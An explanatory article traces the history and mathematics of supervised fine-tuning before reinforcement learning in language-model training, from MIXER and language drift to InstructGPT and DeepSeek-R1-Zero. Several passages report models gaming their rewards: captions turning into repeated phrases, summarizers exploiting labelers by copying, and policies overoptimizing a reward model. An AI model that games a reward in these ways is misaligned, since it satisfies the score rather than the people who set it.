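# Why supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning in language-model training, and what goes wrong when base models skip it

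## Base models, imitation and reward: the concepts needed

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the longest stage, pretraining, a neural network adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Post-training follows, usually with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model trains on example prompts with good answers and becomes more likely to produce such answers. In RL, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, describe RL after pretraining and SFT as the standard pipeline and question whether this order is necessary.

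The question became practical in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with RL directly after pretraining. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the model became strong at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Both outcomes are closely related to how a pretrained model behaves before fine-tuning.

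### A prompt is the start of a document

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this process marks any part of the text as a request, so the model produces a likely continuation of the prompt, as it would for the opening of any document.

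A base model spreads its probability over the plausible continuations of a text. The line "Why is the sky blue?" could be followed by an explanation of how air scatters sunlight on a science page, by "Why is grass green?" on a worksheet or in a list of children's questions, or by a reply in Spanish in a forum thread with an English title and mostly Spanish-speaking members. With made-up numbers, the model might give 30% to an English answer, 50% to more questions and 20% to the Spanish reply. Printing a worksheet is not a failure, because pretraining trained the model to continue whatever kind of document the text seems to come from.

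Real base models do this. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced a fine-tuned version of the base model GPT-3, includes a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3's printed completion is a list of similar requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain the big bang, explain evolution. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for a three-sentence summary of an article, where a base model would probably write more of the article instead. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) adds that base models sometimes repeat the input or produce variations on the question.

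Context can narrow the guess. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a simple template, with markers for where the query ends and the answer begins, that consistently gets base models to respond. Worked examples in the prompt help further, but they don't close the gap with fine-tuned models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), human labelers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of GPT-3, to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt contained examples, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs 71% of the time. OpenAI described the fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

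### Imitation

SFT works on pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^*$. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. The loss is the negative log-probability of the example answer, and because the model writes token by token, it splits into a sum over the answer's $T$ tokens, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out:

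$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^*_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y^*_2 \mid x, y^*_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y^*_T \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{T-1})\big]$$

Each term in the sum trains the model to put more probability on the token the expert wrote next, given the prompt and the expert's answer so far. Developers commonly include only the answer's tokens in the sum, so that the model does not also train on writing the user's question.

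An answer that the model gives a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.2, while one it gives a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7. The loss is therefore largest on the examples the model is least likely to write, even if it would never have written them by itself.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the same loss treats making up a fact the same as choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model towards every human demonstration, including bad ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of RL post-training, says that imitation can teach a model what people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge, which is the usual reason for adding RL.

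### Reward

In RL the model under training goes by the name of policy, and an answer sampled from it for scoring is a rollout. A reward function $r(x,y)$ assigns each rollout a number. The objective is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The important part is the subscript. In SFT the answers come from a dataset, while here they come from $\pi_\theta$ itself. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) puts the two gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters, next to each other:

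$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Both contain the same term, which raises the log-probability of an answer. **SFT applies it to an answer that somebody supplied, so it can raise the probability of an answer the model would never produce. RL applies it only to answers the policy has sampled, so it can only reweight those.**

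Suppose the developers want the sky question answered inside a particular pair of tags, and the base model gives that form a probability of one in a billion. If we treat each complete answer as one option with its own score, which a softmax function turns into a probability $p$, then SFT pushes the score of an example answer up with strength $1-p$, or practically 1. If only the tagged answer earns a reward (of 1), RL pushes its score up with expected strength $p(1-p)$, or about one billionth. In practice, RL would almost certainly give it no push at all, because with eight rollouts on each of 100,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the tagged form even once is below one in a thousand. Researchers call the probability that the starting model already gives to good answers coverage, and RL depends on it in a way that SFT does not.

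This is a statement about single updates, and several facts limit what follows from it. A softmax never outputs exactly zero. Answers share parameters, so reinforcing one changes the probability of other, unsampled answers. Rewarding partial success can also lead the policy step by step to behavior it could not have reached directly. Pretraining may also supply enough coverage earlier than expected. Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to intermediate pretraining checkpoints and found it effective very early, often on a par with SFT followed by RL.

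### Where the score comes from

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers train a reward model: a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by adding one new output layer. Human labelers saw two summaries of the same Reddit post and chose the better one. If $y_w$ is the chosen summary and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for the reward model $r_\phi$ is

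$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the network in effect gives the labeler's choice a 50% chance, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen summary leads by 2 points, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference enters, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it afterwards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The training pairs consist of reasonable attempts at the task. No comparison in such a dataset pins down the score of a worksheet of further questions, and yet the network will output a number for one.

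A verifiable reward needs no such network, because a rule computes it. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise; for programming problems, the code has to pass tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. The model must put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that the rule can find it. Many developers add a format reward, a score for putting the output in the required form. A rule checks only what its author wrote into it, so if it checks only whether the physics is right, the Spanish explanation of the sky scores as well as the English one.

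### The KL penalty

Most recipes subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference, which gives the penalty its name. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty, so with $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference incurs a penalty of 0.23. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

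Their reference was the SFT model, produced by the first stage of the three-stage recipe that OpenAI developed between 2020 and 2022. In a run that skips SFT, the natural reference is the base model, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour that the developers want to change. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a rewarded answer can gain at most a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, over an unrewarded one. Even after perfect optimization, the tagged answer would rise from one in a billion to only about one in 45,000. DeepSeek avoided this limit by periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy.

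### PPO and GRPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between sampling from the policy and making several passes of gradient updates over the samples. PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each action (in a language model, each token) to a narrow band such as 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to move the policy further based on one batch.

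The updates in PPO do not use the raw reward. They use the advantage, meaning how much better an answer did than expected, and PPO trains a separate value model to supply the expectation. That network is usually about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and grades each against the others:

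$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

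GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas common PPO implementations subtract it from the reward at each token. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that the per-token penalty adds up over a long answer and may discourage long reasoning.

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every numerator is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes only the KL term. The problem is not limited to GRPO, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023).

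### Uninformative rewards and the "cold start"

A reward carries no useful information when all the answers sampled for a prompt get the same score, when the scoring rule cannot parse the output, or when the text is unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

These problems can overlap. If a parser gives zero to every output without tags, a formatting problem can leave a whole group with equal scores, and learning stalls. A reward model scoring unfamiliar text is worse in one respect, because its scores will differ and training will push the policy toward the higher-scoring outputs whether or not they are better. Parsing problems are common enough that developers plan for them. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that the base model did not reliably produce the required tags, which made the reward ambiguous, and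 that an SFT stage before RL was meant to fix this. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* likewise needed SFT to produce well-formed outputs that could be graded during RL.

The literature calls this situation a "cold start", but also uses the term for the remedy. *DeepSeek-R1* uses both senses. The first is the unstable early phase of RL on an unprepared base model. The second appears in "cold-start data", the few thousand long worked examples on which DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model to prevent that instability. Later work mostly keeps the second sense. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, for instance, refers to an "SFT cold-start phase". "Cold-start SFT" is the less ambiguous term for a short SFT stage, on a small dataset, to prepare a base model for RL.

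## 2015 to 2019: the first supervised starts for text trained by reward

The first systems to combine imitation and reward for text had no base model to start from. In 2015, a translation or captioning network typically began with random parameters and learned both the language and the task from one dataset of paired inputs and outputs.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) identified two weaknesses in training recurrent networks by imitation alone. First, the network always receives the correct previous words during training but receives its own in use, so an early mistake puts it in a situation it has never trained on, a problem they call exposure bias. Second, the loss is computed one word at a time, whereas researchers judge the finished text with scores such as BLEU or ROUGE-2. BLEU measures how many runs of one to four words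 an output shares with a human reference, and ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output. These scores don't vary smoothly with the network's parameters, so ordinary gradient training can't optimize them directly, but RL can.

### Thousands of words at every step

Ranzato and colleagues built on REINFORCE, an RL algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The network writes a complete text, receives a score $r$ for it, and compares $r$ with an estimate $\bar{r}_t$ of the score to be expected at that point. Let $o_t$ be the raw scores that the network gives to all words in the vocabulary at step $t$, $p_t$ the probabilities it derives from them, and $\mathbf{1}(w_t)$ a vector with a 1 for the sampled word and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss is then

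$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} = (r - \bar{r}_t)\,\big(p_t - \mathbf{1}(w_t)\big)$$

REINFORCE thus makes the sampled words more likely when the text scores above expectation and less likely when it scores below.

Training by reward requires some samples to score better than others. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word headlines, and a random network gives them all roughly the same probability. The chance that four random words match a particular four-word run in the reference is one in $10^{16}$. Because BLEU multiplies the match rates for the different run lengths, its plain form is zero for a text with no four-word match. Practically every sample therefore gets the same score, so the network learns nothing. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time.

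Imitation makes the search much smaller. Perplexity measures roughly how many words the network is choosing between at each step. It was about 10,000 for a random network and 50 for one trained on one of the paper's datasets. That leaves around $10^{17}$ plausible ten-word headlines instead of $10^{40}$. This is still far too many to try, but a good fraction of them will share phrases with the reference, so their scores differ.

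### MIXER

The algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues proposed, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), moves from imitation to reward gradually, starting at the end of the text. Cross-entropy is the imitation loss, the same one that SFT uses. For writing headlines of up to 15 words, the best schedule was:

1. Train on the human headlines with cross-entropy alone for 20 epochs (passes through the data).
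2. For the next 5 epochs, keep cross-entropy for all but the last two words. The network samples those two itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score of the whole headline.
3. Extend REINFORCE to the last four words for 5 epochs, then to the last six, and continue until it covers the whole headline.

For translation, the best schedule trained with cross-entropy for 25 epochs, then switched to the reward-based loss three words at a time. Mixing the two losses from a random start, without this gradual switch, also failed.

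| Task and metric | Imitation only | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

DAD (Data as Demonstrator) is an earlier method that keeps the imitation loss but sometimes feeds the network its own previous word. On translation, it achieved most of MIXER's gain without any reward, so the gain there probably came mainly from training on the network's own output. On headlines, DAD did worse than plain imitation, so the reward is a better explanation for MIXER's gain on that task. But the gain did not extend to every metric. When trained with ROUGE as the reward, MIXER scored 5.80 BLEU on headlines, below the 8.16 of a network trained only by imitation.

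Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, reimplemented MIXER and found it "very sensitive" to the schedule, the learning rate and other settings. They needed ten attempts with different settings to get its best result, while their own method gave about the same result each time they ran it. They attributed MIXER's sensitivity to the way it credits every word with the score of the whole text. Their method estimates the value of each word separately by sampling several ways to finish the caption at each position and averaging their scores.

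This change let them drop the gradual mixing, but they kept the supervised start because a network choosing from 8,855 words would otherwise begin with "random walks through exponentially many possible paths". But the supervised start didn't protect them from a bad reward. When they rewarded only SPICE, a metric that measures whether a caption has the right objects and relations but is little affected by grammar, the captions turned into long strings of repeated phrases about buses on streets.

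### How far down the list can a reward reach?

By the end of the decade, the usual order in machine translation was supervised training first, then RL. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes RL as a way to refine a model already trained with cross-entropy, and adds that RL had little room to improve on recent strong baselines. Wu, Tian and colleagues were more optimistic in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They called RL training unstable but reported a state-of-the-art result on a Chinese–English benchmark.

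Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, asked what the reward contributed to such gains. They first simulated a single word choice, starting from the scores that a trained translation model gave to its 30,715 tokens at one position. They designated one token as correct and ran REINFORCE with a reward of 2 for that token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most likely, and 0 for all others.

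The correct token became the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose after a million steps, about as many as Choshen and colleagues estimated for a real training run. As with the tagged answer, REINFORCE hardly ever samples such a token. It mostly samples likelier tokens, which receive smaller rewards.

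The simulation leaves out the possible help from shared parameters, but Choshen and colleagues also trained a full German–English system. RL raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, and the correct token ranked first somewhat more often, mostly moving up from second. Correct tokens that started lower showed little consistent movement. In about half the contexts where the pretrained model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower, so RL could not correct many of the model's errors.

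They then repeated the run with a constant reward of 1 for every output, and BLEU rose to 30.72, nearly the same as before. They argue that REINFORCE tends to make likely words even more likely whatever the reward. Suppose a token has probability 0.9 and every sample earns 1. Nine times out of ten, the network samples that token and its score rises by 0.1 times the learning rate. One time in ten, it samples something else and the token's score falls by 0.9 times the learning rate. The average change is zero, but most individual updates favor the token that was already most likely. Choshen and colleagues suspected that this sharpening, rather than the information in the reward, accounted for at least part of the BLEU gain.

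Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the broader conclusion. They used RL to adapt a model trained on one translation dataset to TED talks, where it had much more to learn. The reward raised BLEU from 20.35 to 24.86, while a constant reward gave no notable improvement. A method that scores five sampled translations of the same sentence against each other, as GRPO later did with answers, reached 27.08. More varied sampling also moved correct words up from the lowest ranks of the model's predictions, which Choshen and colleagues had feared was nearly impossible.

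So rewards do matter when the model still has something to learn from them. But supervised training on the same TED talks reached 29.38, higher than any of the RL runs. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also agreed that all of their RL methods would fail from scratch, because a random policy would never sample a translation with a non-zero reward.

Choshen and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the huge vocabulary and the scarcity of rewarded sentences. Go has neither problem. A player has at most 361 points to choose from, and every finished game has a winner, so even games between random players produce a useful score. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) still started with imitation. Its network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) left out the human games and started from random play. After three days of training,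 it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Unlike REINFORCE, it also had a search procedure that looked ahead at each move and gave the network better moves to learn from. The "Zero" meant that it used no human game data, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero echoes the name. The parallel is loose, since DeepSeek's model had already trained on an enormous amount of human text.

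### Language drift

A supervised start solves the sampling problem, but its effects may not last once training on the reward begins. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, when they trained networks to negotiate. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls, each with private values for the items. A network trained to imitate these dialogues wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

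Lewis and colleagues then had the network negotiate with a copy of itself, using the points it won as the reward. When RL updated both copies, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers froze the partner and added one supervised update after every four RL updates. The resulting agent beat the imitation-only one by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average. With people, however, it closed fewer deals than the imitation-only agent (67% against 77%) and scored slightly lower on average (4.3 against 4.7).

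Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe language drift as the gradual loss of the syntactic and semantic properties of language when training rewards only success at the task. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, had found a way to measure it. They chained two translation networks, one from French to English and one from English to German, both trained first on human translations. RL then rewarded the first network according to how much probability the second gave to the correct German sentence, so the English mattered only as input to the second network.

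The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 BLEU, while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Training had produced a code that worked better between the networks than English did, at least under this reward. Lee and colleagues had to cap message length because the first network tended to repeat the same token.

The drift improved the German very little. When the researchers froze the first network to keep the English from changing, and trained only the second, the German still reached 22.37. When they trained both networks but added the message's probability under an English language model to the reward, the English recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the language model's training data, and the German rose further, to about 27. But a fluent message can still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message that says democracy is a political system when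 it should say "2 elephants and 1 lion". They therefore also rewarded messages that matched a photograph of the scene, which raised the English to 26.24 in the best case.

Lu and colleagues went back to imitation instead. Their method repeatedly copies the current model, trains the copy with the task reward, and has the original imitate the copy's outputs. This countered drift in both a toy game and a translation game with natural language. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), notes that the first-stage corpus can be task-related or generic, since its role is to give the agents a reasonable starting point.

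The messages in these experiments drifted because the reward didn't depend on whether they were good English. The same gap in the reward matters for reasoning models that mix languages, although those models switch between human languages rather than inventing a code.

### GPT-2 and human preferences

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, already wrote fluent English after pretraining on a large text collection, so RL no longer needed a supervised start on a task dataset just to get beyond random words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested RL on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Human labelers picked the best of four outputs, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores. A KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point throughout the run.

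In two of the four tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. For these, Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books. They call this supervised fine-tuning, but the books contain no prompts paired with example answers, so it was closer to extra pretraining on the right kind of text. After RL training on 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the resulting model to the one without RL ("zero-shot") 86% of the time for descriptiveness and 88% for sentiment.

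The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For both, RL started directly from the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues appended "TL;DR:" to each text, a cue that often comes before a summary on Reddit, and used 60,000 comparisons. To control the form of the output, they gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break in the right range of positions. Labelers preferred the result to zero-shot GPT-2 96% of the time for Reddit and 91% for news.

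The RL-trained models wrote summaries mostly by copying, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Ziegler and colleagues call the models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preamble. When a post began with a word like "hi" or "hello", the model copied the first three words only 0.2% of the time, compared with 28.3% across all posts.

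This is an example of RL reweighting what a base model already does. Zero-shot GPT-2 copied some of the time, and the sentences it copied were accurate. The labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, so the reward favored copying.

Which outputs the labelers saw also mattered. In the online runs, they compared new summaries from the current policy throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model as training went on. In the offline runs, all comparisons came from the original GPT-2, so the reward model had to score text increasingly unlike its training data. According to the introduction, labelers preferred the online version 71% of the time on Reddit posts, though the figure in the results table is 64%. On the style tasks, the two versions did about equally well.

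Ziegler and colleagues also tested a supervised start for summarization by fine-tuning GPT-2 on human-written summaries and then applying the same RL with 60,000 comparisons. In each cell below, the first number is for Reddit posts and the second for news.

| | RL directly from GPT-2 | RL after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average ROUGE score | 11.2 / 28.7 | 12.5 / 31.6 |
| Whole sentences copied | 71% / 98% | 6% / 30% |
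| Accurate summaries out of 30 | 26 / 29 | 11 / 20 |
| Share of head-to-head wins with labelers | 80% / 74% | 20% / 26% |

Of all the training methods in the paper, the supervised start produced summaries that best matched human ones, with far less copying. But these models also made many more false statements because they paraphrased badly, for example by swapping names. Labelers clearly preferred the models that had skipped supervised training.

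This result does not show that skipping SFT is better in general. The same labelers preferred the copying models to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, and they liked a baseline that printed the first three sentences of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked mainly for copying, a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate, and that their quality control had missed it. When Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization in 2020, they started RL from a supervised model.

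## 2020 to 2022: how supervised fine-tuning became the first of three stages

When Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries, they fixed much of what had gone wrong in 2019. They trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored the results. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers also started RL from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. When they compared their work with the 2019 study, they listed larger models, better-supervised labelers and technical changes such as a separate value model, but not the supervised start, which they described only as part of the setup.

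### One supervised model, five jobs

The example summaries cost nothing to write, because Reddit users often end a long post with their own short version. After filtering, the dataset had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on it for one epoch, then used the resulting supervised models in five places:

1. They wrote most of the summaries that labelers compared.
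2. They provided the initial parameters of the reward model.
3. They provided the initial parameters of the policy.
4. They served as the fixed reference in the KL penalty.
5. They indirectly provided the initial parameters of PPO's value model, which started as a copy of the reward model.

Every model-written summary in the roughly 65,000 comparisons used to train the paper's final reward model came from a supervised model or from an RL policy that had started from one, and none came from a plain pretrained model. About 63% of the comparisons involved only human reference summaries and ordinary samples from supervised models. Another 14% or so included a summary that an earlier reward model had scored highest among many supervised samples. The remaining 23% included a summary from an RL policy.

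Removing the supervised stage would therefore change every later step. Labelers would compare continuations from the base model, some of which would not be summaries, so the reward model would learn partly to tell summaries from other text. The policy would also start as the base model, and the KL penalty would keep it close to that starting point. Keeping the old reward model would not avoid the problem, because it would be scoring text unlike its training data. RL from a base model is still possible, as the 2019 experiments had shown, but these changes make it harder to isolate the effect of the supervised stage.

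Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when a policy moves far from the supervised model by varying the strength of the KL penalty. With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries better. With more, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. For the final models they chose $\beta = 0.05$. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at a KL divergence of 18 from its supervised reference, so the penalty subtracted an average of 0.9 points from its reward.

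Labelers preferred that policy's summaries to the human reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. RL-trained models wrote longer summaries, and the extra length explained about a third of their advantage over supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that RL adds something to SFT, but it does not show that RL needed SFT first. All six PPO policies that the paper lists started from a supervised model. The results on news articles, which labelers rated from 1 to 7, even suggest that the supervised stage did not always help:

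| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with example summaries in the prompt | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| Fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, then RL | 4.86 | 5.25 |

At the larger size, the pretrained model scored higher than the supervised one. The comparison somewhat favors the pretrained model, because only its prompt contained examples of news summaries. Still, a prompted base model was evidently a usable summarizer, and RL could have started from it.

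Starting with supervised fine-tuning may have reduced copying, the main flaw of the 2019 models. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's score on a measure of word pairs shared with the original post fell from 61% after pretraining to 49% after SFT and 46% after RL. The better-trained labelers could also explain why RL did not bring the copying back.

### InstructGPT makes it step one

Stiennon and colleagues described three steps: collecting comparisons, training a reward model and running RL. The supervised model already existed before the first step. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues revised the scheme for InstructGPT, which had to follow instructions of all kinds. They merged the first two steps into one and made SFT the first step, producing the familiar sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO.

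| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labelers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | Mostly labelers, some OpenAI customers | Wrote an answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Mostly OpenAI's customers, some labelers | Ranked 4 to 9 model outputs per prompt |
| PPO | 31,000 | OpenAI's customers | Nothing |

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, to write demonstrations and rank outputs. They also wrote the first prompts, because customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI then trained early InstructGPT models with SFT alone and put them on its public test page, the Playground. Labelers wrote most of the prompts for SFT, but the instructions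 that customers typed into the Playground supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO, the RL algorithm that trained the SFT model further.

In the first stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 epochs. The loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise after the first epoch, which is normally a sign to stop, but they continued because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. They picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score. A model that is worse at predicting the exact words of new demonstrations can still write answers that people prefer.

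**Stage 2.** Labelers ranked several outputs at once, which produced more comparisons for the same effort, since four outputs yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Most outputs came from supervised policies. The reward model again started from an SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because reward model training could become unstable at the larger size.

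In stage 3, PPO started from the SFT model, with a KL penalty at every token for diverging from it. RL made the models worse at some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates that raised the probability of pretraining text greatly reduced these declines, and the name InstructGPT usually refers to the models trained this way.

Labelers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, then the SFT model, then the models trained with PPO. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time.

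The kind of supervised data also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts, and the T0 model won only 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues note that public datasets concentrate on tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. These two tasks made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

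The main comparison does not include a GPT-3 model trained directly with PPO, without fine-tuning on the demonstrations first. The ranking therefore shows how much RL improved a supervised model, but not how much of the final quality depended on starting from one.

### A prompt in place of demonstrations

Anthropic found a starting model that didn't require thousands of written answers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the company's researchers began every conversation with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented dialogues between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. A base model given this prompt would usually continue writing the assistant's lines. The researchers left unprompted models out of their tests with people because those models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or signal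 the end of a reply.

A prompt this long takes up much of the model's 8,192-token window and wastes computation. Fine-tuning on the 14 dialogues would remove the need for the prompt, but it would teach the model something different from what the prompt does. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common but does not predict 64 as the next token of a new text.

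Their alternative, context distillation, trains a model to behave as if the prompt were still there. Let $C$ be the prompt, $X$ a text from a large corpus, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the new one. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

The original model is given the text with the prompt in front and outputs probabilities for each next token. The distilled model is given the text alone and trained to match those probabilities. If the prompted model gives "Sure" 60% and "Yes" 30%, the distilled model is trained towards the same percentages. Ordinary SFT would instead raise the probability of whichever word the human demonstrator had written. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little.

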